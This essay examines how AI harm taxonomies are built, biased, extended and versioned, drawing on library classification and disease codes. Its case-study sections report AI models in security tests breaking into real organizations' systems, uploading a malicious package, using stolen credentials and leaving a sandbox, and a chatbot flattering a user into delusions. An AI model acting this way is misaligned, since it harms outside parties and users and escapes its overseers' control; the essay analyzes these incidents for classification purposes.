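The way the collection grew probably reinforced this pattern, because people tend to recommend work they know. Of the first 43 documents, 13 came from following citations and 9 from experts' suggestions. All 22 documents added later came from suggestions, which the team sought partly by asking people who had written documents already in the collection.

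AI companies also had some influence. Authors in industry wrote 15 of the 65 documents, and the most common affiliation was Google DeepMind, with five. The Domain Taxonomy began with DeepMind's list, which included harms the company itself could cause, such as discrimination and environmental damage. But Slattery and colleagues accept that a starting framework acts as a "lens", and a trade union or a disability group might have started its list with different harms.

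Because the incident databases depend on press reports, they also underrepresent harms in some countries. A journalist has to hear of the harm, an editor has to publish the story, and somebody who can read it has to send it to the database. If each of these steps is half as likely in one country as in another, the first country will have an eighth as many recorded incidents (½ × ½ × ½) for the same amount of harm. Adding categories won't correct this. The databases would need people who read the local press and, where there isn't much of a press, people who ask residents directly about harms.

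### Rewriting a taxonomy in local terms

Even a harm that the general taxonomies include may look different to the people who suffer it. Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, argue that each sector should rewrite the general taxonomies for itself. They borrow the term "vernacularization" from Sally Engle Merry, an anthropologist who studied how communities adopt human rights. A community vernacularizes principles by taking the ones it finds useful and reworking them to fit its own values, rather than having specialists translate them into equivalent words.

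Kennedy and Vargas Campos use the example of education, where unusual norms apply, such as limits on pupils' speech and more tolerance of surveillance by teachers. They turn the general category "Misinformation Harms" into "Accuracy, Authenticity and Treatment Harms". Under the new category, when a chatbot teaches a pupil something false, the harm includes weakened trust in the teacher and a lost chance to learn, as well as the false belief. The pupil may fail the class, and the teacher may get the blame for the software's mistake, which a general taxonomy could easily miss.

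The example also shows how hard the method is. Kennedy and Vargas Campos drew the values from writing about education rather than from a community, so the example only illustrates what a community might produce. Few teachers would report a "reduced capacity to contribute to social transformation", one of the four harms on the list. Many parents would also dispute the premise that schools exist to transform society. A community can be as divided as the general public, and somebody has to decide who speaks for it.

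Kennedy and Vargas Campos acknowledge that the work takes time and money, and that researchers need the cooperation of people who may have good reasons to refuse it, such as undocumented immigrants. They want to keep general taxonomies, which they think are still useful for law and policy.

### Correct the terms or show the dispute?

Berman's remedy of finding and changing bad headings is the most direct. Knowlton's figures show that it can work, at least over thirty years, and it is easier than redesigning a scheme. But a correction can introduce a new fault, as "Paraphilias" shows, and people with power can use the same procedure for their own purposes, as with "Lake America".

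Hjørland and Bragato Barros (2024) argue in *Domain Analysis Versus Facet Analysis* that removing bias is only worthwhile if the system is fundamentally sound, and they don't think the Library of Congress headings are. They suggest that readers might do better by searching the words in titles. They may be right about priorities, but people insulted by a heading shouldn't have to wait for a complete redesign when the heading could be renamed much sooner.

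Emily Drabinski, a former president of the American Library Association, doubts that corrections can ever rid a catalogue of bias. LLRX's *Classification as Colonization* summarizes her view that the bias in catalogues passes for technical objectivity. Correcting a catalogue can make the remaining bias even harder to notice, because readers may assume that experts have settled the matter. Drabinski would rather show users that people disagree about the categories.

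The Library's record for the lake does very little of this. It shows that the heading changed in September 2026, but not who ordered the change or who objected. An AI harm taxonomy could do more by adding a sentence beside each disputed category. The entry for fraud might include a note that the category covers fake sexual images, which many people would call sexual abuse. Adding these notes takes little work, but they don't help readers who see only the totals in a chart, and they wouldn't justify keeping a bad category.

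Communities can also write their own vocabularies. Librarianship.ca reports that after the Library of Congress renamed Lake Ontario, Canada's national library created its own heading with the old name and told its staff to use it. It also describes a Saskatchewan project that asked Indigenous groups which terms they preferred and turned the answers into subject headings. The people concerned are the best authorities on what to call them, but not necessarily on how often a harm occurs or what caused it, so an AI taxonomy might let them choose names without letting them decide everything else.

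The last remedy is for makers of a classification to declare their point of view. Hjørland and Bragato Barros hold that no classification can be neutral, including those that critics propose. They want makers to list their sources and explain the choice. Adler and Tennis similarly acknowledge their own privileged positions, but such a general statement doesn't tell readers which categories to distrust. The country figures from Slattery and colleagues are more useful, because a reader in Nairobi can see what is missing.

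An offensive category name needs correcting, and the people it describes should have a large say in the new one. When reasonable people disagree about a parent category, noting the dispute is more honest than choosing one without comment. Neither remedy will add harms that the taxonomy's makers have never heard of. To find those, the makers have to look for more sources, and until they do, they should publish where they have looked.

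### Would the counts still be comparable?

The main objection to local categories is that harms recorded under different lists couldn't be added up or compared. If schools in ten countries each wrote their own list of AI harms, a researcher couldn't tell which country's pupils were worst off.

Everybody's Libraries describes a way to handle differing names. Its author keeps "Lake Ontario" in his own catalogue and uses software to convert between his headings and the Library of Congress's, so that searches work with either name. The conversion works because both names refer to the same lake.

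Software can't convert category totals from one taxonomy to another when the category boundaries differ. Suppose a group of schools has a category called "damaged trust between teachers and pupils", with 50 incidents. In 30 of them a chatbot taught pupils something false, and in 20 a program wrongly accused pupils of cheating. A general taxonomy might put the first group under misinformation and the second under lack of capability. Software that receives only the total of 50 can't work out how many incidents belong in each category.

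One option is to let communities subdivide the general categories but not redraw them. Totals would stay comparable, but fake sexual images would still count as fraud, even if a subcategory described them better. Recording both a local and a general category for each incident is more flexible, but it takes coders longer, which matters most where there are the fewest coders.

The general counts already aren't very comparable between countries, since a country with few journalists appears to have few harms. Defenders of local categories can also point this out, but it is an argument for better reporting. Using different categories in each country would make the counts even less comparable.

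### Do facets reduce bias or move it?

Facets help with some of these faults. The fake picture of the girl doesn't have to fit under a single category, because a coder can record what happened to her in one field and what the boys intended in another. If the scheme has a field for disability, a researcher can find all the cases involving disabled people with one filter. If the field for sex lists men as well as women, neither is treated as the exception.

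Those benefits depend on which facets and values the makers include, and facet analysis gives little help in choosing them. Hjørland and Bragato Barros point out that Mills's first step, sorting a subject's terms into categories, assumes that somebody already has a list of terms. The editors of the Bliss scheme based their draft classification of animals mainly on one book from the 1960s because it was the only comprehensive one. Zoologists have since rejected many of its groupings.

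Mills used a definition of medicine to derive five facets for the subject: kinds of person, parts of the body, processes in the body, treatments, and the people and equipment that provide them. Hjørland and Bragato Barros suspect that this list comes from a biomedical view of illness, though it seems to follow from logic alone. Some doctors reject that view in favour of one that includes psychological and social causes. None of the five facets covers living conditions, so a book on how damp housing makes children ill would have its most important topic outside the main structure.

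A missing value in a faceted scheme is easy to overlook because the scheme allows so many combinations. The illustrative six-facet scheme used earlier for the cloned voice allows 32,000 descriptions of a single harm, but none of them includes sexual abuse. A coder would have to record the girl's case as distress and lost control of her likeness, the same values recorded for the daughter whose voice the fraudster copied. Adding "sexual abuse" to the list of damage would take one line once somebody noticed it was missing.

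## What should happen to a harm that fits no category?

Sexual abuse is an old harm that the illustrative scheme left out by oversight. Other harms are missing from a scheme because nobody had seen them when its makers wrote it. Librarians use "hospitality" to mean a scheme's capacity to add new topics without disturbing the existing ones. A scheme can be hospitable to some new topics but not to others.

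### New combinations, new values and new facets

A new harm is easiest to classify when it combines known values in a new way. Suppose a fraudster uses AI to appear with another man's face in a video job interview, gets hired and steals from the employer. The illustrative scheme can record this as soon as someone discovers it, as money lost by an organization, at work, through content that a user made to do damage. A tree could also include the case if it already had a broad category for fraud, but the connection with hiring would be lost.

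Adding a new value to an existing facet, such as sexual abuse to the list of damage, takes a little more work. The makers have to define the value, but they can leave the other five lists alone.

A new facet is harder to add, because nobody classified earlier incidents by it. Suppose two shops set their prices with AI programs. Each program works as its maker intended, but together they settle on high prices and customers overpay. The scheme can record the lost money, but not that the harm came from two systems interacting. The number of systems involved probably deserves its own facet. Adding "interacted with another AI system" to the list of what the system did would mix two principles of division, since an incident can involve one system or several, whatever those systems did.

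In 2025, Slattery and colleagues added a subdomain for multi-agent risks to the MIT AI Risk Repository. They screen experts' suggestions for new documents about every three months, and one document they accepted was a paper by Hammond and colleagues on the risks of AI systems interacting with one another. The new subdomain covers conflict and collusion between systems, and failures that spread from one system to the next. It went at the end of its domain, so no other subdomain had to be renumbered. But the Repository allows each risk only one subdomain, so price-fixing by AI programs can count as either a multi-agent risk or an economic one, a choice that a facet would have avoided.

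### Why combinations can't cover everything

Hjørland accepts that faceted schemes may make new subjects easier to place, since classifiers can often build them from existing parts, but he denies that every new subject is a combination of old elements. His argument comes from Thomas Kuhn, the philosopher of science, who held that successive scientific theories use different systems of concepts, so two theories can use the same word to mean different things. Before Copernicus, for example, astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets, but not the Earth. Nobody could have reached the modern idea of a planet by combining entries from an older list of heavenly bodies, because the list rested on a mistaken theory.

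Hjørland's argument doesn't favor enumerative schemes over faceted ones, because he thinks a new system of concepts calls for a new classification in either case. The argument also doesn't establish how often combining existing concepts fails. Most new AI harms don't involve a change of theory. For example, a scam that uses a new tool can still be classified as a scam. The argument is stronger where a scheme applies a concept made for people, such as intention, to AI systems.

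### What "Other" records and hides

Most schemes have a residual category, such as "Other", for whatever fits nowhere else. *Residual Categories* (Star, 2010) lists some of the labels used for them, including "don't know", "refused to answer", "none of the above" and "incoherent", which mean different things. Similarly, a coder who ticks "Other" on an incident form may mean that the news report was vague, that two values applied equally well, or that the scheme lacks the right value. Only the last reason indicates a gap in the scheme.

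The MIT Repository's coders found that their value for "ambiguous" causes mixed unclear risks with risks caused by something other than people or AI, such as aliens, which one document mentioned. They separated the two, then merged them again in the next round to keep the scheme simple. "Other" now accounts for 20% of the Repository's risks under entity, 25% under timing and 31% under intent. About 7% of risks have "Other" in all three fields. If one of those risks had an entirely new kind of cause, a reader couldn't tell it from an unclearly described risk by the codes alone.

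Slattery and colleagues could code 1,390 of their 1,612 risks (86%) by cause and 1,409 (87%) by domain. Of the 222 risks not coded by cause, the team left out 135 because the documents gave too little information and 87 because they didn't meet its definition of a risk, so these risks weren't left out for lack of a category. Without those 87, the share coded by cause rises to 91%. But the coded risks include those marked "Other" in every field, so the Causal Taxonomy usefully describes fewer risks than the percentage suggests.

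Star also gives a more serious example of cases that fit no category. In the late 1970s, doctors began to see unusual diseases in young gay men, which turned out to be the start of the AIDS epidemic. Puzzling cases among other people, such as blood transfusion recipients, stayed unclassified for several years.

The size of "Other" also depends on whether a classification spreads vague cases across many categories or groups them together. Early international lists of causes of death spread them over many small categories. Jacques Bertillon, who led the work on those lists, estimated that combining these categories would put more than half the deaths in Paris in 1900 under "other". But Star, citing her work with Bowker, notes that clumping residual cases in one area can make that area's data statistically useless.

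### Learning from what doesn't fit

The "Other" category can still help reveal new harms if somebody monitors it. Suppose a database adds 1,000 incidents a year, and coders put 40 of them under "Other". If the number rises to 90 the next year, a new harm may have appeared, but the coders may also have become more cautious or the news reports vaguer. Somebody would have to read the 90 descriptions to find out. Fifty similar cases would be a much better sign of a new harm than 90 unrelated ones.

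Slattery and colleagues used misfits in this way when they built the Domain Taxonomy. They tried to sort the first 100 risks into DeepMind's categories and grouped the ones that didn't fit by theme. This gave them a new domain for AI system failures, and new subdomains for competition between developers and governance failure. They then tried another 100 risks, followed by the remaining 577 in the database at that time.

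One draft added a category for lethal autonomous weapons, though it already had one for weapon development, and the next draft dropped the addition. In the final round, the team decided that the category for AI systems pursuing their own goals mixed what a system does with what it can do, so they moved dangerous capabilities into their own category.

The residue can be very large when a scheme comes only from published advice. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, studied how people respond to AI incidents. They began with a taxonomy of 23 kinds of response, which MIT researchers had compiled from 13 published frameworks. A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the responses from thousands of news articles and drafted categories for them, and the researchers checked by hand which ones the MIT taxonomy lacked. They added nine. When the model labelled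 the responses in 6,893 articles, 9,629 of its 23,994 labels (40%) fell in the new categories. (The paper's own figure of 67% compares the new labels with the old ones, not with the total.)

The additions include lawsuits, regulators' orders, compensation, product withdrawals and denials of responsibility. Frameworks of good practice understandably had no category for denial.

These labels describe responses, so the 40% does not estimate how many AI harms lack a category. The same model drafted categories and later applied the finished list, which may have favoured the new categories. The researchers reviewed 300 of the classified texts by hand, but they judged accuracy by their own agreement about the labels. Still, the method alone is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

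An alarm triggered by growth in "Other" can miss a new harm that fits an existing category badly, because coders will probably put the harm in that category instead.

### Delusions during long chatbot conversations

Since 2025, journalists and doctors have described people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Suppose a man spends six hours a day for a month discussing his theory of physics with a chatbot, which praises it in every reply. He comes to believe that he has made a historic discovery and that the government is watching him. He stops sleeping and loses his job.

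The Repository's nearest subdomain is "Overreliance and unsafe use", which covers emotional dependence on AI systems and inappropriate expectations of them. The man trusted the chatbot too much, but so would a tourist who followed a chatbot's directions to a closed museum. The subdomain for false information would also fit, since he formed false beliefs. Neither subdomain captures how his beliefs and the chatbot's replies strengthened each other for a month, which seems to be the distinctive feature of this case.

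The obvious causal coding is AI, unintentional and post-deployment. That combination is the second most common in the Repository, covering 15% of its risks, and it applies equally well to a chatbot that invents a legal precedent. The coding is also open to dispute, because the company may have trained the chatbot to be agreeable and the man chose to go on talking. The Repository's coders enter "Other" when more than one value applies, so a coder who noticed these complications could produce a less informative record than one who missed them.

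The illustrative scheme does slightly better because it has a value for harm to a few people over time. It has no value for mental illness, so a coder would have to choose between distress and injury. "Made content" describes both the chatbot and the tool that cloned the daughter's voice, so it doesn't distinguish them. Adding "mental illness" as a kind of damage and "reinforced a user's beliefs" as something an AI system can do would fix most of this, and no new facet seems necessary.

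Coding the case cannot establish what caused the man's illness. He may already have been falling ill, in which case the long conversations were partly a symptom. A coder could record the illness as a potential harm of the chatbot until there is better evidence.

### Break-ins during safety tests

Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' computers during security tests. In each test, a model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve secret information. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

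In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. A third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, stopped when it identified its target as real.

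The table gives the most natural coding of the two cases under the Causal Taxonomy.

| | The man's delusions | The break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| **Entity** | AI, or "Other" if the company's design and the man's choices count too | AI, or "Other" because people left the connection open |
| **Intent** | Unintentional | Depends on what the models believed |
| **Timing** | Post-deployment | Pre-deployment |
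| **What is lost** | The month in which the beliefs grew | The outsiders who suffered, and the models' disregard of the evidence |

Intent is the hardest part to classify. The Repository counts a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The models clearly expected to break into something. Whether they expected to harm a real company depends on whether they believed they were in a simulation, and Anthropic has changed its view on that. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) concluded that the models mostly thought the real systems were part of the exercise, and called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment.

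By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards the convenient answer. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A coder who relied on the July report might have chosen "unintentional", while one who relied on the September report would want a value between the two the taxonomy offers.

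Criminal law has such a value in "reckless", which describes someone who knows that an act may do harm and does it anyway. Adding "reckless" to the list would help, but Hjørland's argument would apply again, because recklessness depends on what somebody knows. Anthropic admits that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. If researchers decide that "belief" is the wrong concept for whatever drives a model's behaviour, "intentional" and "unintentional" will need new definitions, and adding a third value won't be enough.

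Timing is easier to code but no more useful. The Repository treats deployment as the point when the public starts using a product, so a test before release is pre-deployment. That is correct, but pre-deployment harm usually means something like a flaw in the training data, not an attack on strangers. Less than 2% of the Repository's risks are intentional acts by an AI system before deployment. The important factor in these incidents was whether the system could reach the outside world. That could be a new facet, with values such as "sealed off", "connected by mistake" and "open to the public", and it would apply to any AI system, including a released one.

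The break-ins also fit the Domain Taxonomy badly. Cyberattacks belong to the domain for malicious actors, but nobody here was malicious. The category "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" is defined broadly enough to include the incidents, but its name is misleading because Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

Anthropic doesn't consider the incidents a new kind of misalignment, because it had already reported milder forms of the same behaviour. It is judging its own models, although it has arranged for METR, an independent evaluation group, to investigate. Even if Anthropic is right, a harm taxonomy has to record more than the model's behaviour, because a familiar fault can produce an incident that existing categories describe poorly.

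### Spare codes for new diseases

Doctors have the same problem with new diseases, and they can't wait years for the next edition of a classification. ICD-10, the predecessor of ICD-11, therefore has a block of codes, U00 to U49, for new diseases of uncertain cause and for emergencies. Some of these codes have no meaning until the World Health Organization (WHO) assigns one. According to a note in *Chapter XXII Codes for special purposes*, from Britain's National Health Service, the empty codes are listed so that every electronic system already contains them and hospitals can start using one as soon as WHO tells them what it stands for.

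WHO activated its first codes for COVID-19 in February 2020, according to its *Emergency use ICD codes for COVID-19 disease outbreak* (2024). U07.1 was for cases that a laboratory had confirmed, and U07.2 was for cases that doctors diagnosed from symptoms or contacts. The separate codes let doctors record a probable case without presenting it as confirmed. *Syndromic surveillance* reports that emergency doctors in France used U07.1 as soon as their software included it in mid-February.

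WHO also chose names carefully. When it added a code for lasting illness in September 2020, it used the neutral phrase "post-covid", which leaves open whether the infection caused the later condition. An early name for AIDS, "gay-related immune deficiency", was much worse because it tied the disease to one group of patients when other people had it too.

An emergency code can later become a permanent one, but this doesn't happen automatically. WHO's *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems 10th Revision* (2016) lists Zika at U06.9, in the block for provisional and emergency codes. Zika had a regular code, A92.5, from 1 January 2019, but SARS was still in the provisional block in the 2019 version, long after the 2003 outbreak.

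The comparison with AI harms is imperfect. A laboratory can test for a virus, but no test shows that a chatbot caused a delusion. National health systems also follow WHO's instructions, whereas no organization can tell every AI incident database to start using a new code immediately.

### A procedure for admitting new harms

An incident database could keep spare codes too, with rules for what happens to them afterwards. The coder would first describe in plain words who did what and who suffered, so that editors could reclassify the case years later using details that a code doesn't record. The coder would then fill in every facet that fits and choose the nearest existing category, marking it "poor fit" where necessary. If the man's delusions were filed under overreliance, that mark would distinguish them from cases that fit the category.

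If no existing value fits something important, an editor would assign a provisional label. The label should describe what people observed and leave the cause open. "Delusions during heavy chatbot use" is better than "AI-induced psychosis". "System under test damaged outside computers" is better than "AI escape", because the Claude models went through an open connection. The longer label would also cover an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models did break out of an isolated test environment, then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

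Every three months, as often as the Repository's team screens new documents, the editors would read every case that is filed under "Other", fits its category poorly or has a provisional label. A language model could group similar cases first, but people should read the groups.

The editors also need a threshold for taking up a label, and a simple count isn't enough. Australia and New Zealand's classification of occupations puts jobs held by too few people into categories called "not elsewhere classified". Star points out that this rule makes "Prime Minister" an insignificant residual category, and that a similar rule for diseases would hide rare cases of bubonic plague. The threshold should therefore be lower for more severe harms, as in these illustrative figures.

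| Worst damage so far | Separate incidents needed |
|---|---|
| Minor or easily reversed | 10 |
| Serious, such as a lasting illness or a lost livelihood | 3 |
| Death, or damage that could spread widely | 1 |

If two reports of a new harm arrive each quarter, reaching a threshold of ten takes 15 months, while a serious harm qualifies at the second quarterly review. The break-ins would qualify at once, because anyone could have downloaded the malicious package while it was on PyPI. This helps because it is unclear how to count them. Anthropic lists four incidents, but an editor interested in the configuration mistake might count one, because the same outside partner built all the tests.

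A label that reached the threshold would get a full review, not automatic admission, because the editors would still need to decide what warrant supports it. They could promote it to a new value or facet, or merge it with an existing category if the cases turned out to be the same. They could also remove it if the evidence no longer supported it, for example if researchers found that heavy chatbot users become delusional no more often than similar people who never use chatbots. The descriptions would stay in the database in every case. A label that hasn't reached its threshold after a year should lapse unless an editor renews it, or the provisional list will fill up with forgotten entries.

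### Too many new categories

Adding labels quickly creates a problem because new labels tend to overlap. Suppose 24 people have experiences like the man's. One editor labels some of them "delusions during heavy chatbot use", another uses "harm from chatbot flattery", and a third uses "emotional dependence on AI". If each label gets eight cases and a review requires ten, none is reviewed, even though there are more than twice as many cases as needed. Lowering the threshold to three, as for a serious harm, would trigger reviews, but the editors would review the same problem three times. Popchanovska and colleagues' list has a mild form of this problem, since their new category for investigating incidents overlaps with an old one for responding to them.

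The COVID-19 codes also overlapped. *Syndromic surveillance* lists nine codes that French emergency departments used for the disease between February and June 2020. Doctors used them 171,185 times, and the most common, U07.1, made up only 42% of those uses, so counting it alone would have missed more than half. The French researchers counted all nine together, which they could do because they had a list of codes that meant roughly the same thing.

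The problem was smaller in the United States. *Use of and Comorbidities Associated With Diagnostic Codes for COVID-19*, a study of insurance claims, found that hospitals soon stopped using an older coronavirus code once the new code, U07.1, became available, though some other health workers kept using the older one. A search for U07.1 alone after 1 April 2020 would have missed 9,714 patients, or 3.4% of those with either code.

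Old categories can also cause this kind of error. *Covid Adult Mortality in Brazil* reports that coders there first recorded COVID-19 deaths under the code for SARS, a related disease. In July 2020 the health ministry told them to revise the records. A reader of the original figures could have concluded that SARS had come back.

A few rules would limit the overlap without slowing the additions much. Editors could search the existing labels before making a new one, and one person could approve every new label. Since every incident would also be filed under the nearest established category, the provisional labels wouldn't change the published totals. If the three chatbot labels turned out to describe a single harm, an editor could merge them in an afternoon. Finding the same 24 cases among hundreds of records marked only "overreliance" would take much longer.

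## How can a taxonomy change without spoiling its old records?

A new category usually takes cases from an old one, so adding it also changes what the old one covers. Earlier records keep their old labels, and unless someone revises them, "fraud" can cover different cases in 2025 than in 2027. If the editors never change the categories, the labels stay comparable but become less useful over time.

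The editors of Dewey's scheme have been trying for most of its history to reconcile two aims, which they call "integrity of numbers" and "keeping pace with knowledge".

### Dewey's pigeonholes

From the second edition of his classification, in 1885, Melvil Dewey held firmly that a number should keep its meaning, so that libraries wouldn't have to reclassify their books whenever a new edition came out. Hjørland, in *Dewey Decimal Classification (DDC)*, quotes his warning to the Royal Society that a classification is only a set of pigeonholes for filing papers. Dewey thought a man who tore his pigeonholes apart every few years would seem "a little lacking in balance".

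The drawback is that the shelf order goes out of date. Hjørland gives the example of birds, which ornithologists have recently reclassified. Amateur birdwatchers already use the new order in their checklists, so a library that keeps the old one will confuse some of the people most likely to want its bird books.

The first fourteen editions of the Dewey Decimal Classification mostly added subdivisions, according to Cockshutt in *Dewey Today*. The seventeenth, in 1965, moved many topics so that related subjects would be together. Librarians objected to the moves, though not to their aim. The Library of Congress and commercial suppliers would use the new numbers in the records they sold or shared, so a library's new books would arrive with new numbers even if it couldn't afford to relabel the old ones.

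Moving a topic does more damage if the editors then reuse its old number for something else. At the time of Dewey's seventeenth edition, they waited 25 years before reusing a number. Under the later rule, given in OCLC's *Dewey Decimal Classification glossary*, they usually wait until a number has been vacant for two consecutive editions. Satija (2013), in *Briefs on the 19th (1979) to the 23rd Edition (2011)*, reports that editions appear every seven to ten years, so the wait is roughly 14 to 20 years.

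The exception is a complete revision, which librarians used to call a phoenix schedule. The editors keep the main number for a subject but replace nearly all its subdivisions at once, as they did with sociology in 1979 and music in 1989. Afterwards, an old music book and a new one can have the same number but cover different topics.

Computing also got a rebuilt section, though not strictly a phoenix, because its main number, 001.6, changed too. The twentieth edition of Dewey's *Dewey Decimal Classification and Relative Index* (1989) has computer science at 004, programming at 005 and special methods at 006. Artificial intelligence moved from the old section on communication to 006.3. The editors left 001.6 empty, so if a library didn't relabel its old computing books, they were separated from the new ones but not mixed with books on another subject.

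The new arrangement needed changes almost immediately. The editors revised parts of it in 1996, and OCLC describes the same three sections as "completely updated" in the next edition, published in 2003.

### Eugenics in 18 places

*The Strange Case of Eugenics* (Tennis, 2012) traces how Dewey's editions classified eugenics from 1911 onwards. It was first classed as a biological science, lost that place in the 1950s, and moved at other times too. The table gives its numbers in six of the decades Tennis studied.

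| Decade | Philosophy and psychology | Social sciences | Science | Technology, including medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910s | | | 575.1, 575.6 | 613.94 |
| 1940s | 136.3 | 301.323, 364.3018, 364.42 | 575.1 | 613.94 |
| 1950s | | 301.323, 364.42 | | 612.63, 613.94 |
| 1960s | | | | 613.94 |
| 1980s | 174.25 | 323.97, 362.36, 363.92, 363.97, 363.98, 364.42 | | 613.94 |
| 2000s | 176 | 323, 362.36, 363.92, 363.97, 364.4 | | 613.94 |

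Over the whole period, eugenics had 18 different numbers. By 1989 these included numbers under criminology (364), civil rights (323) and professional ethics (174). Only 613.94, in the section on promoting health, lasted throughout, and even that became hard to find in 1965, when the index had no entry for eugenics.

The worst case is 575.6, a number once used for eugenics that later editors gave to the reproductive parts of plants. A library that never relabelled its books may have a eugenics tract from 1915 shelved among works on flowers. Such a library has lost what Tennis calls "collocative integrity", the scheme's ability to keep books on the same subject together.

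Relabelling the books isn't simple either. When librarians could no longer use 575.1 for eugenics in the 1950s, four other numbers remained, two in the social sciences and two in medicine. The old number doesn't determine which of the four is right, so a librarian would have to look at each book.

Tennis studied the scheme itself, not how libraries numbered their books, and he assumed that libraries leave old numbers unchanged. Satija supports this assumption, reporting that only a few libraries carry out the changes and that some librarians hate doing it, although he gives no figures. Tennis also deliberately chose an extreme case, whereas other subjects, such as anatomy, hardly moved. His study therefore shows how badly a subject can scatter, but not how often this happens.

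### A fall in fraud that never happened

Readers are less likely to notice a misclassified incident in a chart than a eugenics book in an odd place on a shelf, because the chart shows only totals.

Suppose an incident database adds 100 cases of "fraud and manipulation" every year. Seventy are scams, and the other 30 are fake sexual images, which are put there because no other category fits them better. At the start of 2026, the editors create a category for sexual abuse. Coders use it for new incidents, but nobody recodes the old ones.

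| Year | Fraud, as recorded | Sexual abuse, as recorded | Fraud, if recoded | Sexual abuse, if recoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| 2025 | 100 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| 2026 | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| 2027 | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 |

Only the categories changed in 2026, but the recorded figures show fraud falling by 30% and a new kind of sexual abuse appearing. The running total for sexual abuse is also wrong, at 60 cases instead of 120.

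The same split can hide a real trend. If scams had risen from 70 to 100 in 2026, the recorded figure for fraud would have stayed at 100, and the chart would not have shown the 43% increase.

A sudden step like the one in the table might lead a careful reader to look for a change in the rules. The change would be harder to spot if coders adopted the new category slowly, using it for 10 cases in the first year, 20 in the second and 30 in the third, because the rising count would look just like a growing problem.

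### Versions, numbers and definitions

The MIT AI Risk Repository has numbered versions, which is a good start. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists four, beginning in August 2024 with 43 documents and about 770 categories of risk. Three updates then added 31 documents, for a total of 74. But the announcement of version 4 still gives the total as 65, which was the figure for version 3. Slattery and colleagues' published figures are also for 65 documents. Anyone who quotes a percentage of the Repository's documents should therefore say which version it comes from.

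A version number is less helpful if people don't know what changed. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) describes a plan to report changes to risk definitions each quarter, and possibly to add or remove categories later. Added categories are easy to see, but a new definition can move cases in or out of a category while its name and number stay the same. The team later added a subdomain for multi-agent risks. If an older risk about interacting AI systems is still filed elsewhere, the new subdomain will look smaller than it should.

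The Repository also comes close to reusing a number, since 4.2 means fraud on the website and cyberattacks in the paper. A researcher who combined data from the two by number alone would count fraud as cyberattacks.

The AI Incident Database has a policy that could keep changes to a taxonomy from spoiling its old records. The *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (30 May 2025) sets out how the database's managers decide whether to host a new taxonomy. They want each category to have a unique identifier and, ideally, to be able to match the categories with those of other major taxonomies. They also prefer makers who have already applied their taxonomy to the relevant incidents, will apply it to new ones and will clarify it when something proves ambiguous.

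These are sensible preferences, but a clarification can change which category future incidents fall into. The policy has no rule for handling existing labels when this happens. It could require makers to date each revision and either recode the old incidents or mark which revision each label came from.

The AI Incident Database preserves old labels by hosting several taxonomies side by side. When it added the MIT taxonomy, it kept CSET's labels, so a researcher who began a study with CSET's categories can finish it with them. But a hosted copy can fall behind the original. The database's *MIT* page describes its copy as provisional, and the copy still lacks the subdomain for multi-agent risks.

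### One taxonomy for several datasets

The MIT AI Risk Navigator uses a shared taxonomy for its four datasets, so the team only has to classify each dataset once. If each dataset had its own categories, the team would need a separate crosswalk, or matching table, for every pair of datasets. That would mean six crosswalks for four datasets, and 21 for the seven that the MIT AI Risk Initiative expects to have.

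The disadvantage is that the team has to update every dataset whenever the shared taxonomy changes. If the team added a subdomain and recoded the risks and the laws but not the incidents, the page for that subdomain would show plenty of research and several laws but no incidents. An official might then conclude that the harm had never occurred.

Sharing categories also doesn't make the datasets' numbers comparable. The Navigator's developer, Spencer Michaels, describes its pages as "co-location rather than synthesis", so readers have to work out for themselves how the datasets connect. That limit is reasonable, because a law and a scam are different kinds of unit even if both are filed under fraud.

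### Recode, keep or convert?

The most thorough way to handle a changed taxonomy is to recode every record from the original reports. This corrects both the trend and the individual records, so someone looking for cases of sexual abuse can find the ones from 2024. It also takes the most work, and it succeeds only if the database has kept the reports and they contain the facts the new taxonomy needs. For instance, a new facet for the number of AI systems involved would have many gaps for older incidents because few journalists thought to ask.

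Keeping dated versions takes much less work than recoding old records. The editors leave the old labels alone and record which version of the taxonomy each one came from. A chart can then show a break at 2026 instead of a false fall, though it still can't show whether fraud went up or down across the break. Old versions are worth keeping even if the editors recode everything, because a regulator deciding whether a company should have reported an incident in 2026 needs the categories from that year.

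The third option is a crosswalk, which converts one set of labels into another without anyone rereading the reports. Dewey's editors publish crosswalks called "equivalence tables". According to OCLC, these list the old numbers with their new equivalents, and the new numbers with their old ones, for any section that has been extensively or completely revised.

Crosswalks work well when each old category matches exactly one new category. They also work when several categories merge into one, because the editors can add the totals. In the fraud example, a researcher who wants a long trend can recombine the two new categories. That gives 70 + 30 = 100 in both 2026 and 2027, which is comparable with the 100 in each earlier year. The trend is accurate, but it uses the old combined category, which few people like.

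You can't split an old category without more information, as with the schools' total for damaged trust. An old total of 100 "fraud" cases could consist of 70 scams and 30 fake images, or 95 and 5, because both kinds have the same label.

Researchers can estimate the missing split by coding one year's incidents under both versions. If 30 of the old category's 100 incidents in 2026 turn out to be sexual abuse, they could apply that 30% share to earlier years. But this assumes that the mix has stayed the same. If apps for making fake nude pictures became popular only in 2025, the true number for 2024 might be 5 out of 100, and the estimate of 30 would hide a sixfold increase.

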